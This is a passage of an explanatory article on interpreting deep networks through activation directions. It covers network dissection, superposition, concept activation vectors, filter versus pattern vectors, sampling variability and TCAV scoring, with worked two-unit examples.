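# Explaining deep networks with representation vectors: what the methods reveal and where they mislead

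## Why researchers look at directions in a network's activations

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the steps in outline, but training on examples sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern them. These networks often work very well, but it is hard to tell why, because nothing in those numbers indicates what any of them is for. One family of methods for finding out looks instead at the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. These methods search the space of activations for directions, called representation vectors, that match concepts people recognise, such as "striped" or "true statement".

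### Activations and projections

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each resulting number belongs to one unit, or neuron. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a unit is a channel, which is one small filter that the layer applies at every position in the picture, so each unit produces a coarse map of where it responds.

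A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input. A layer with two units gives a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point with one axis per unit. A layer with 256 units gives a point in a 256-dimensional space, which we can't draw but can work with using the same arithmetic.

Most of that arithmetic is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If one list is an activation and the other is a direction of length 1, the dot product is the projection of the activation onto that direction, meaning how far the activation extends that way. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Reading off a single unit is also a projection, onto (1, 0) or (0, 1), so anyone who studies units has already chosen the directions along the axes over others.

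A linear classifier makes a yes-or-no decision by taking the dot product of an activation and a list of weights, adding a constant and checking whether the total is above zero. The weights are a direction, and a common way to get a representation vector is to train a linear classifier to separate activations for examples with a concept from activations for examples without it. These examples are called a probe dataset. In practice they define the concept, so "striped" means whatever distinguishes the pictures labeled striped from the others.

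The gradient of an output lists, for each unit, how fast the output would change if that unit's value rose slightly. The gradient's dot product with a direction of length 1 gives the output's rate of change for a small step in that direction.

### Explaining what a network contains

In their survey *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) sorted methods by what they try to explain. An explanation of processing describes why a particular input led to a particular output, and they compare it to a program's execution trace. An explanation of representation describes what information the network holds, which is closer to describing a program's data structures. The survey also has a category for networks designed to be easier to explain.

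The case for studying representation is partly one of bulk. ResNet, a popular image classifier, performs about ten billion operations on a single picture. All of that work passes through roughly 100 layers, each with between 64 and 2,048 channels, and there is far less to look at in a layer than in the operations that lead up to it. Gilpin and colleagues divide the study of representation by how finely it cuts these layers:

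- By layer, researchers take everything a layer computes and see what else it is good for. One group fed the output of a layer from an object classifier into a simple classifier and got a good system for telling bird species apart.
- By unit, they look for the inputs that make a single unit respond most, or measure how well that unit locates some kind of object.
- By vector, they study other directions, formed by combining units.

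A 2018 survey devoted two sentences to vectors and named one method, concept activation vectors, which researchers fit to examples of a concept. The survey found fewer methods for explaining representations than for explaining processing, and attributed this to the difficulty of evaluating them.

That difficulty relates to the survey's two standards for an explanation, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the explanation. Completeness is how accurately it describes the system's operation, and an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The two standards conflict, since a printout of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete but impossible for a person to understand. An explanation such as "This direction means striped" is very easy to understand and leaves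 out nearly everything the network does. Representation vectors start with explanations of this second kind, so most of the hard questions about them concern how much of the network's behaviour they account for.

### Why a concept might lie on several units

The simplest reason is that a layer has too few units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network might need to make sense of a complicated scene. If every concept needed its own unit, most could not be represented, but there are many more combinations of units than single units.

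In some layers, there is also no reason for a concept to line up with a single unit rather than some other direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words. If you apply a random invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, though every unit now represents something different. The same is true of the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer in most language models. Where a layer applies a function such as the ReLU to each unit separately, this no longer holds, and there is some incentive for features to line up with units, though they may still not do so.

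None of this would favour directions over more complicated shapes were it not for how the next layer works. It begins by forming weighted sums, so a unit there can pick up anything that lies along a direction in one step, and would need further layers to pick up most other things. Elhage and colleagues take this as one argument for the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions. (A feature is whatever the network encodes, whether or not people have a word for it. The team considered three definitions of the term and worked, without much attachment, with "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit".)

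### Are units better than random directions?

For a while, the evidence suggested that individual units were no more meaningful than other directions in a network's activations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found "no distinction" between individual units in the higher layers and random linear combinations of them. The images that project furthest along a random direction also seem to share a theme. On this view, a shared theme among the images that most activate a unit is not evidence that the unit has a dedicated role.

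In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each unit matched a labelled concept, rather than relying on impressions. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, with most of the labels marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above that level. They compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept by intersection over union, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it left the ranking of networks stable. They measured a layer's interpretability by counting the distinct concepts for which it had a detector.

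The team tested the older claim on a version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. The team randomly rotated this 256-dimensional space and recounted the concepts along the new axes, each of which mixes all the old units. The count fell by 80%, but it should have stayed about the same if random combinations were as meaningful as units. Partial rotations lowered the count less, and the drop grew with the angle.

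In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 81 object detectors, covering 40 distinct objects, in the unrotated last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. An AlexNet trained to classify objects had 49 detectors for 21 objects. These figures leave out colours, textures and other kinds of concept, but they indicate that the layer had detectors for dozens of concepts before the rotation reduced that number.

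The rotation did not reduce the network's ability to tell scenes apart, because reversing it at the input to the next layer gives exactly the same outputs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also tried a harder test, in which the later layers had to learn from a rotated representation without the reversal. Those layers reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% for layers retrained on the unrotated representation. A network's performance is therefore a poor guide to whether its units are readable.

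The earlier work probably found no difference because it relied on the images with the strongest responses, and a handful of those can make almost any direction seem to represent a single concept. Zhou and colleagues show a random combination of units whose top images are consistently heads, but which matches heads less well than the best single unit when scored on the whole dataset.

So units match concepts better than random directions do, at least in this kind of network. That is a weaker result than it may sound, since nobody proposes to explain a network with random directions. The rotation also didn't remove any concepts from the layer. The direction that detected lamps is still there, but it no longer runs along an axis, so someone who looked only at units would miss it.

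### Are units better than chosen directions?

The more demanding comparison is between the best single unit for a concept and a combination of units fitted to that concept. Fong and Vedaldi ran it on an AlexNet trained to classify objects, with Broden as the probe dataset. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter (their word for a unit) so that the weighted combination would either mark the concept's regions in an image or detect whether the image contained the concept. They scored the results on images not used for fitting.

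At conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts when marking regions and 88.1% when classifying images. Many of the exceptions seem to result from poor fitting. Of 133 concepts for which the combination was worse at classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. Very small objects also caused problems in the region-marking task.

The combinations can be small. For classification, using more than 50 filters helped little for most categories of concept, and using more than 15 helped little for scenes. For marking regions, materials and object parts did best with 8 filters, while colours did best with 128. A single filter can also help represent several concepts. For example, one conv5 filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps with all three animals.

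Some of the combination's advantage comes from having hundreds of adjustable weights, where a single filter has none. Testing on held-out images protects against overfitting, but it can't show that the network itself combines the filters in this way. Single filters are still meaningful, and a good one for "dog" is usually part, but not all, of the "dog" direction. From the third layer on, for about 80% of the concepts in the region-marking task, the filters that did well alone also tended to get the larger weights.

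### Superposition

Combinations solve the shortage of units only up to a point. A space of 256 dimensions has room for 256 directions at right angles to one another, and any further direction must overlap with some of them. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a layer uses overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand, in which a layer with two units represents three features. The features' directions are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, they take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and apply a ReLU. Suppose each active feature has a strength of 1. If only one feature is active, it reads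 1 and the other two read 0. If two are active, each reads 0.5 and the third reads 0. If all three are active, their directions cancel and all three read 0.

| Active features | Activation | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 on the other two. The ReLU sets these to zero, so recovery is perfect. When two features are active, only those two show up, at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is present, so no method of reading the layer could distinguish the two cases.

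Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly two coincide on about one input in 140 and all three on one in 8,000. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of this frequency in small networks trained to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

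A space with more dimensions can hold more directions with little overlap. For three directions in a plane, the largest overlap between any two is at least 0.5, as in the example. For 1,197 directions in 256 dimensions, which is one for each Broden concept in a layer the size of conv5, the same classical bound, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, is only about 0.055, though a given arrangement may not reach it.

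Superposition would explain why so many units respond to several unrelated things. In the example, the first unit rises with feature A and falls with B and C, so it can't have a single meaning. But mixed units don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that turning two perpendicular features by 45° makes both units respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap. Elhage and colleagues also said it was "very unclear" how much of their toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones. The idea has still shaped much later work, including sparse autoencoders, which search for overlapping directions without labelled concepts. It also implies that a reading along a single vector may include a bit of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

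### Present, used and correctly named

Suppose a researcher finds a direction along which striped pictures project further than other pictures. To conclude that the network detects stripes and relies on them, the researcher needs separate evidence that the concept is present in the activations, that the network uses it, and that "striped" is the right name for the direction.

The presence of information about a concept is the easiest to establish. The information is there if a classifier can predict the concept better with the activations of new inputs than without them. Failure is harder to interpret, because a linear classifier that scores poorly may be too simple for the way the layer stores the concept. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features stored on one unit in opposite directions, so that the activation is one feature's value minus the other's. As the features become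 rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each, however rare they are.

A linear classifier could read a concept from a layer even if the network didn't use that concept to compute a class score. Suppose a layer has two units, the concept lies along (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier projection, and the network computes the score for some class as 4 times the first unit minus 3 times the second. The gradient of the score is (4, −3), and its dot product with the concept direction is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so moving along that direction doesn't change the score. For example, the score is 5 at the activation (2, 1) and still 5 one unit along the concept direction, at (2.6, 1.8).

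Researchers can also give the wrong label to a direction that the network does use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which counts linear combinations of neurons as units, gives the hypothetical example of a unit that responds to pets. Given images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit activates only on the dogs and the cat. A test that checks only whether the activating images fit the label gives both "pet" and "animal" a perfect score, because it ignores the animals that did not activate the unit. Intersection over union, the measure from Network Dissection, penalizes "animal" for those images, scoring it 0.5 and "pet" 1. Of the 18 scoring methods compared in the paper, it was one of only five that passed two basic checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

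## Fitting a vector to a concept from examples

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) set out the standard method for fitting a vector to examples of a concept and called the result a concept activation vector (CAV). They wanted people to be able to test a trained network for concepts they choose themselves, so the examples don't have to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its labels.

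### The recipe

To fit a CAV for "striped", a researcher:

1. chooses positive examples, such as photos of striped objects, and negative examples, usually random photos;
2. runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer;
3. trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart;
4. takes the classifier's weights as the vector.

The classifier's boundary is the set of points where its total is zero. The weights form a vector that is normal (at right angles) to this boundary and points towards the positive examples. The total rises fastest in that direction and doesn't change along the boundary.

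The sets of examples can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 images from a search engine in some experiments. Fitting the vector doesn't change the network. Each layer needs its own vector, because a direction in one layer's space has no meaning in another's.

Random negatives work less well for telling related concepts apart, because concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to get similar vectors. Training the classifier on brown hair against black hair instead gives what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV. If the concepts are "striped", "dotted" and "meshed", the negatives for "striped" are the examples of the other two. A projection onto this vector measures whether a picture is more striped than dotted or meshed, which is not quite the same as how striped it is. *ConEx* (2026), a recent method for mapping where concepts appear in an image, also uses examples of other concepts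 as negatives.

A classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of images, even random ones, so the user needs to check that the vector matches the concept. Kim and colleagues did this by taking images they had not used for fitting and sorting them by cosine similarity to the vector. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. When they sorted neckties with a vector for "model women", the top three showed women in neckties.

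Sorting is useful for revealing things the user didn't mean to include, such as office clothing in the "CEO" vector. It is less useful for confirming a label, since the top images for a random direction can also seem to share a theme.

### Filter vectors and pattern vectors

The direction that best separates two sets of activations can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) call a classifier's weights a filter and contrast it with a pattern, which estimates how the activations change when the concept is present.

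Both come from fitting a simple linear model, but the models run in opposite directions. Let *a* be an example's activation and *t* its label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A filter predicts the label from the activation. In ridge regression, one common way to fit it, the researcher chooses the vector *h* and the constant *b* that minimise

Σ (*t* − *a*·*h* − *b*)² + λ‖*h*‖²

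where the sum runs over the examples and the last term discourages large weights, by an amount that λ controls. Support vector machines, the most common choice for CAVs, and logistic regression measure the error differently but also predict the label from the activation.

A pattern predicts the activation from the label. The researcher chooses *h* and *b*, which is now a list with one entry per unit, to minimise

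Σ ‖*a* − *t h* − *b*‖²

The solution is the covariance between each unit and the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no concept, this is simply the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it:

*h* = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Computing the pattern requires no tuning. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the ridge filter points in almost the same direction as the pattern if the two sets of examples are the same size and the ridge penalty λ is large enough.

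### A case with two units

Suppose a layer has two units. When the concept is present, the first unit's average activation rises by 1 and the second's doesn't change. Both units also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. This noise has a variance of 1 in each unit and a covariance of 0.8, so when it pushes one unit up, it usually pushes the other up too.

The pattern vector is (1, 0), which is how the concept changes the activations. The best filter points along (1, −0.8). The second unit carries no information about the concept on its own, but it predicts part of the noise in the first unit, and subtracting 0.8 times the second unit removes that part. The remaining variance is 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6.

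| Vector | Gap between the two averages | Standard deviation of the noise | Examples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Filter (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |

The last column assumes normally distributed noise, equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and a cut-off halfway between the averages. The filter is the better detector, but someone who read it as a description of the concept would wrongly conclude that the second unit falls when the concept appears. The filter is 39° away from the concept's true direction, and adding it to an activation would lower the second unit, which the concept never does.

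In cases like this one, if the filter's weight on the first unit is 1, its weight on the second is minus the covariance divided by the second unit's variance. Pahde and colleagues prove the matching result for a two-unit case in which they rotate the noise direction.

The filter also depends on the scale of the units. If the first unit's values were ten times larger, the concept would shift the average by (10, 0), and the pattern would still lie along the first axis. A tenth of the weight on the first unit would then give the same total, so the best filter would point along (1, −8), 83° away from the concept's direction. Pahde and colleagues prove that a unit's weight in logistic regression without a penalty always shrinks in this way as the unit's scale grows. Rescaling the units beforehand helps, but they note that people who fit CAVs commonly don't do it.

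### How well the vectors match a known direction

In a real network nobody knows the true direction of a concept, so Pahde and colleagues built datasets in which they could measure it. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin photograph dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. They also generated cartoon birds whose class depends on a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. They could run the same image through the network with and without the concept, and take the difference between the two activations as the concept's true direction for that image.

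Pattern vectors had a higher average cosine similarity to the true directions than filters from a support vector machine did, on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16. The filters were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations improved the filters' alignment, but it remained lower than the patterns'. Deliberately mislabelling some of the examples made the filters' alignment fall quickly, while the patterns' alignment stayed high.

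The yardstick suits pattern vectors because it is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still the relevant one for adding a concept to a network's activations or removing it. For deciding whether a given image contains the concept, Pahde and colleagues concede that filters "might be a better choice". Their example is a system that converts an image into a list of concept readings and then classifies the image from that list. Such a system needs accurate readings, and the direction of the vector used to produce each one matters much less.

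### Context that comes with the concept

A pattern vector averages out noise unrelated to the concept, but it keeps anything that tends to accompany the concept. If most photos of horses also show grass, the difference of the averages includes grass. A filter may include grass too, because grass helps pick out the horses. Either way, the vector is entangled, meaning that it was fitted to one concept but also responds to another.

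Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for this in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted vectors for objects such as cars, dogs and buildings, using 50 images with each object and 50 without. They then tested the vectors on ordinary photos and on photos in which they had replaced the object's background with a random one.

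| Vector | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Without the usual background, the filters and patterns were not much better than chance, which is 50%. Some of the drop may come from the odd look of an object pasted onto an unrelated scene, but accuracy fell far less for the vectors in the last row on the same images. The team fitted those vectors to respond at positions inside the object's outline, much as Fong and Vedaldi did when they marked regions with combinations of filters. The vectors need outlines for training, and they seem to pick up different properties from the ordinary filters. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while the filters responded more to wheels and stretches of road.

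These results also weaken the case for pattern vectors, which scored slightly below filters on both kinds of photo. Patterns were accurate with few examples but did not improve with more, whereas filters did. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 horse photos show grass, the one photo without it barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that photo. They recommend patterns when examples are scarce and filters when there are plenty.

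The same team showed that a vector can detect an object fairly accurately without being fitted to any example of it, so a good accuracy score does not show what a vector was fitted to. They fitted a vector for each of 148 objects, then collected images that the vector wrongly classified as containing the object. They fitted a new vector using only those mistakes as positive examples. The new vectors detected the original objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original vectors. The average cosine similarity between each new vector and its original was 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. The new vectors resemble the originals partly because the researchers used the originals to choose the images, but this less easily explains the new vectors' accuracy.

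Accuracy on the training examples is even less informative. A flattened convolutional layer has far more numbers than there are examples, and logistic regression separated the training sets perfectly for all 148 objects. When perfect separation is possible, many boundaries achieve it, and the fitting algorithm partly determines which one the user gets.

### Sampling variability

The fitted vector varies slightly with the random photos drawn as negatives. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random examples, *N*, grows. They held the concept examples fixed, drew *N* random examples, fitted a vector and repeated the process. They measured variability by adding up the variances of the vector's entries.

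They proved that, under mild conditions, this total falls roughly as 1/*N* for logistic regression, and established similar results for support vector machines and differences of means. Ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance, but the typical distance from the long-run vector falls only with the square root of *N*, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Their experiments used values of *N* from 10 to 300, with 50 vectors for each. The 1/*N* trend held for networks that process images, tables, text, or images together with text. In their test on tabular data, the difference of means gave the steadiest vectors for a given amount of computing time, since it needs only two averages and no repeated optimisation.

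The concept examples are also a sample, and usually a much smaller one. For pattern vectors, the 2025 paper by Schnoor and colleagues gives the full covariance as

Σ⁻/*n*⁻ + Σ⁺/*n*⁺

where Σ⁻ and Σ⁺ are the covariances of the activations without and with the concept, and *n*⁻ and *n*⁺ are the numbers of examples. Take a single unit with a variance of 1 in both sets. With 50 examples of each kind, the variance of the vector's entry is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 random ones, it is about 0.02, and no further supply of random images will bring it below that. Fifty is a realistic number, as Wenkmann and Garreau put the average for a concept in the Broden collection at about 50 examples. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat both sets as random and give the same 1/*N* rate when the total number of examples grows.

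Adding examples from the same source only brings the vector closer to the one that source would give with unlimited examples, and a different source can give a different vector.

### Two datasets, two vectors

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts twice in a ResNet that classifies scenes, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal, two of the image collections in Broden. They measured how well each vector detected its concept by the AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

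The vectors worked well on both datasets, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. But the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock", although the two "rock" vectors had AUCs of 92.6% and 82.8%. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space also have a similarity close to 0, so by this measure the two "rock" vectors were no more similar than a random pair.

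The two-unit case shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a second dataset the concept has the same effect, (1, 0), but the noise covariance is −0.8 instead of 0.8. The best filter on that dataset points along (1, 0.8). Each filter classifies 80% of examples correctly on its own dataset but only 61% on the other, and the cosine similarity between the two filters is 0.22. The pattern vector is (1, 0) on both datasets. So a low similarity between filters doesn't prove that the network represents the concept in two different ways. Comparing the differences of means on the two datasets would help to show whether it does.

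Differences of means would not fix every mismatch, though, because a concept can look different in the two datasets and appear alongside different things. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the overall make-up of the datasets causes the mismatches, and note that 12.0% of Pascal images contain a dog, compared with only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Single units are affected as well as vectors. When they labelled 123 units with Network Dissection, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They suggest using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

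### Choosing the negative examples

The negative examples used to fit a CAV matter as much as the positive ones, though people tend to put their effort into the positives. In the formula for the pattern vector, the averages of the two sets have equal weight.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, encountered this with a network they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They wanted vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels, and used a dataset in which experts had marked each feature as regular, irregular or absent. With random skin images as negatives, the vectors for these features had accuracies of 50–65%, so some were no better than guessing. With images marked "absent" as negatives, the accuracies rose to 60–75%. Vectors for simple visual features that might mislead the network, such as dark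 corners or a ruler, reached 80–90%.

When Nicolson and colleagues used "absent" images as negatives, accuracy was higher, but vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular blood vessels and zero or negative similarity to all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and they think the shared negatives caused it.

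That explanation fits how the vectors are calculated. If both start from the same "absent" average, both include the step from no visible vessels to visible vessels, and they differ only in the part that depends on whether the vessels are regular or irregular. A relative CAV that contrasts regular vessels with irregular ones would cancel the shared step, but it wouldn't indicate whether vessels are visible. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, which measure how often a small step along a vector raises the output for a class. One set detected the concepts too poorly, and the other probably didn't represent the concepts in its labels.

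### Position in the image

For a convolutional layer, the original method flattens the maps of all the channels into one long vector, so a layer with 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid gives a concept vector with 100,352 weights. A channel can have a large weight in one corner of the grid and none in another, so a vector labelled "stripes" can represent "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues produced such vectors on purpose. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and made two probe datasets, one with striped shapes only on the left and one with striped shapes only on the right. To see where a vector was sensitive, they arranged its weights back into a grid and calculated the norm of the channel weights at each position. The average map was even when stripes could appear anywhere in the picture, but when they appeared on only one side, the large values were on that side.

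They used these vectors to test whether a network responds to a concept the same way wherever it appears. They had trained the network to recognise several classes, including "striped triangles on the left". For that class, a step along the "stripes on the left" vector usually raised the output, while the effect of the "stripes on the right" vector was often indistinguishable from that of random vectors. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, as it should for this class.

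More often, the dependence on position is an accident of the probe dataset. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of photos, possibly because sky in the corners indicates an outdoor photo. In the melanoma network, however, the vector for dark borders was sensitive mainly at the top of the image, and refitting it after randomly flipping the example images improved its accuracy but hardly changed the map. This suggests that the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly.

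A simple remedy is to add up each channel's values over all positions before fitting, which leaves one weight per channel. In tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, this raised the filters' accuracy on ordinary photos from 82.9% to 84.8%, and the share of their positive response that fell on the object from 16.1% to 18.6%. It also greatly reduced the response to corners but didn't eliminate it. However, the resulting vector can't represent a position such as "on the left", even when position is part of the concept.

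### Changing the explanation without changing the network

Since the vector depends on the examples, someone can change the explanation by altering the examples, without changing the network. The effect on a pattern vector is easy to calculate. If altering the positive examples shifts their average activation, the vector shifts by the same amount in the same direction. A shift in the negative examples' average moves the vector by the same amount in the opposite direction.

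In the two-unit case, suppose the average activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, so the pattern is (1, 0). Suppose also that a class score rises by 1 when the first unit's activation increases by 1, and by 2 when the second's does. A step of (1, 0) then raises the score by 1, so the concept appears to support the class. If we replace the negatives with other images that lack the concept but have an average activation of (0, 1), the vector becomes (1, −1), and a step along it changes the score by 1 − 2 = −1. The concept now appears to count against the class, although the network and the positive examples are the same.

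This could happen by accident, because "random images" is a loose instruction and different collections have different averages. It could also be deliberate. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a worst case on a small image classifier by manipulating the vector to push the measured effect of a concept on chosen classes up or down. They worked directly with activations inside the network, so the demonstration doesn't establish how much someone could change the measured effect just by choosing or editing photographs.

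## Measuring how a prediction responds to a concept vector

If a vector separates striped pictures from other pictures, a layer's activations carry information about stripes, but that information may not affect what the network predicts. To measure its effect, Kim and colleagues developed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which estimates how the score for a class would change if the activations moved slightly along the vector.

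### From one image to a whole class

Suppose the concept is "striped" and the class is "zebra". The network computes an activation *a* at the chosen layer, and the later layers turn *a* into a zebra score. Kim and colleagues use the logit, which is the score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. If *h* is the function that the later layers compute and *v* is the concept vector scaled to length 1, the directional derivative for an image is

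*S* = lim (*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)) / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

where ε is the size of the step and shrinks to zero. The right-hand side is the dot product of the gradient and the vector. A positive *S* means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that image.

The TCAV score for the class is the share of its images for which *S* is above zero:

TCAV score = (number of images in the class with *S* > 0) / (number of images in the class)

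Suppose a layer has two units and a class has five images, each with its own gradient. The table gives the derivatives for two concept vectors.

| Gradient for the image | *S* along (0.6, 0.8) | *S* along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (−2, 0.5) | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| **TCAV score** | **4/5** | **3/5** |

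The two vectors are only 16° apart, closer than many pairs of fitted vectors in the previous section. The score still falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because the derivative for the third image crosses zero. The changes in the other images' derivatives don't affect the score.

The gradient varies from image to image because the later layers are non-linear. If the network only takes a weighted sum after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so a vector's score can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers for this reason.

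### Testing the score against chance

A high score may be meaningless, because any two sets of images produce a vector and any vector produces a score. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with a different set of random negatives each time, then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple testing.

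The baseline is 0.5 because, when both sets of images are random, swapping them reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2 (as long as no derivative is exactly zero). Scores for random vectors therefore average 0.5, although a single random vector can score far from it. Nicolson and colleagues measured this baseline by fitting vectors to pairs of random sets. They then compared those vectors' scores with the scores of 30 vectors fitted to the concept, using a t-test that allows for unequal variances. The random vectors' average score was usually very close to 0.5.

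The test has caught mistakes. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but its vectors failed the test. Among the textures whose vectors passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

A concept can pass the test without being important. Suppose the scores from 500 refits have an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The concept passes, even though a step along its vector raises the output for barely more than half of the images. The refits also use the same positive examples, so if most of the "CEO" photos show suits, all 500 vectors will also encode suits, and the test won't detect the problem.

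### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to the widely used image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were what people would expect. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, which fitted an earlier finding that images generated to represent a dumbbell also contained an arm.

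Other results suggested bias. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a concept for a particular race, although neither network had labels for gender or race. The signal for race grew stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas texture concepts such as "striped" already influenced predictions in earlier layers.

These results are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers in advance. An "apron" score could reflect gender, or clothing or settings common in the photos of women. A better check would use a network whose reliance on a concept is known by other means.

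The team built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, a picture of a cab always had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, a random word replaced the right one in 30% of pictures. A network could learn to use the image, the caption or both to classify a picture.

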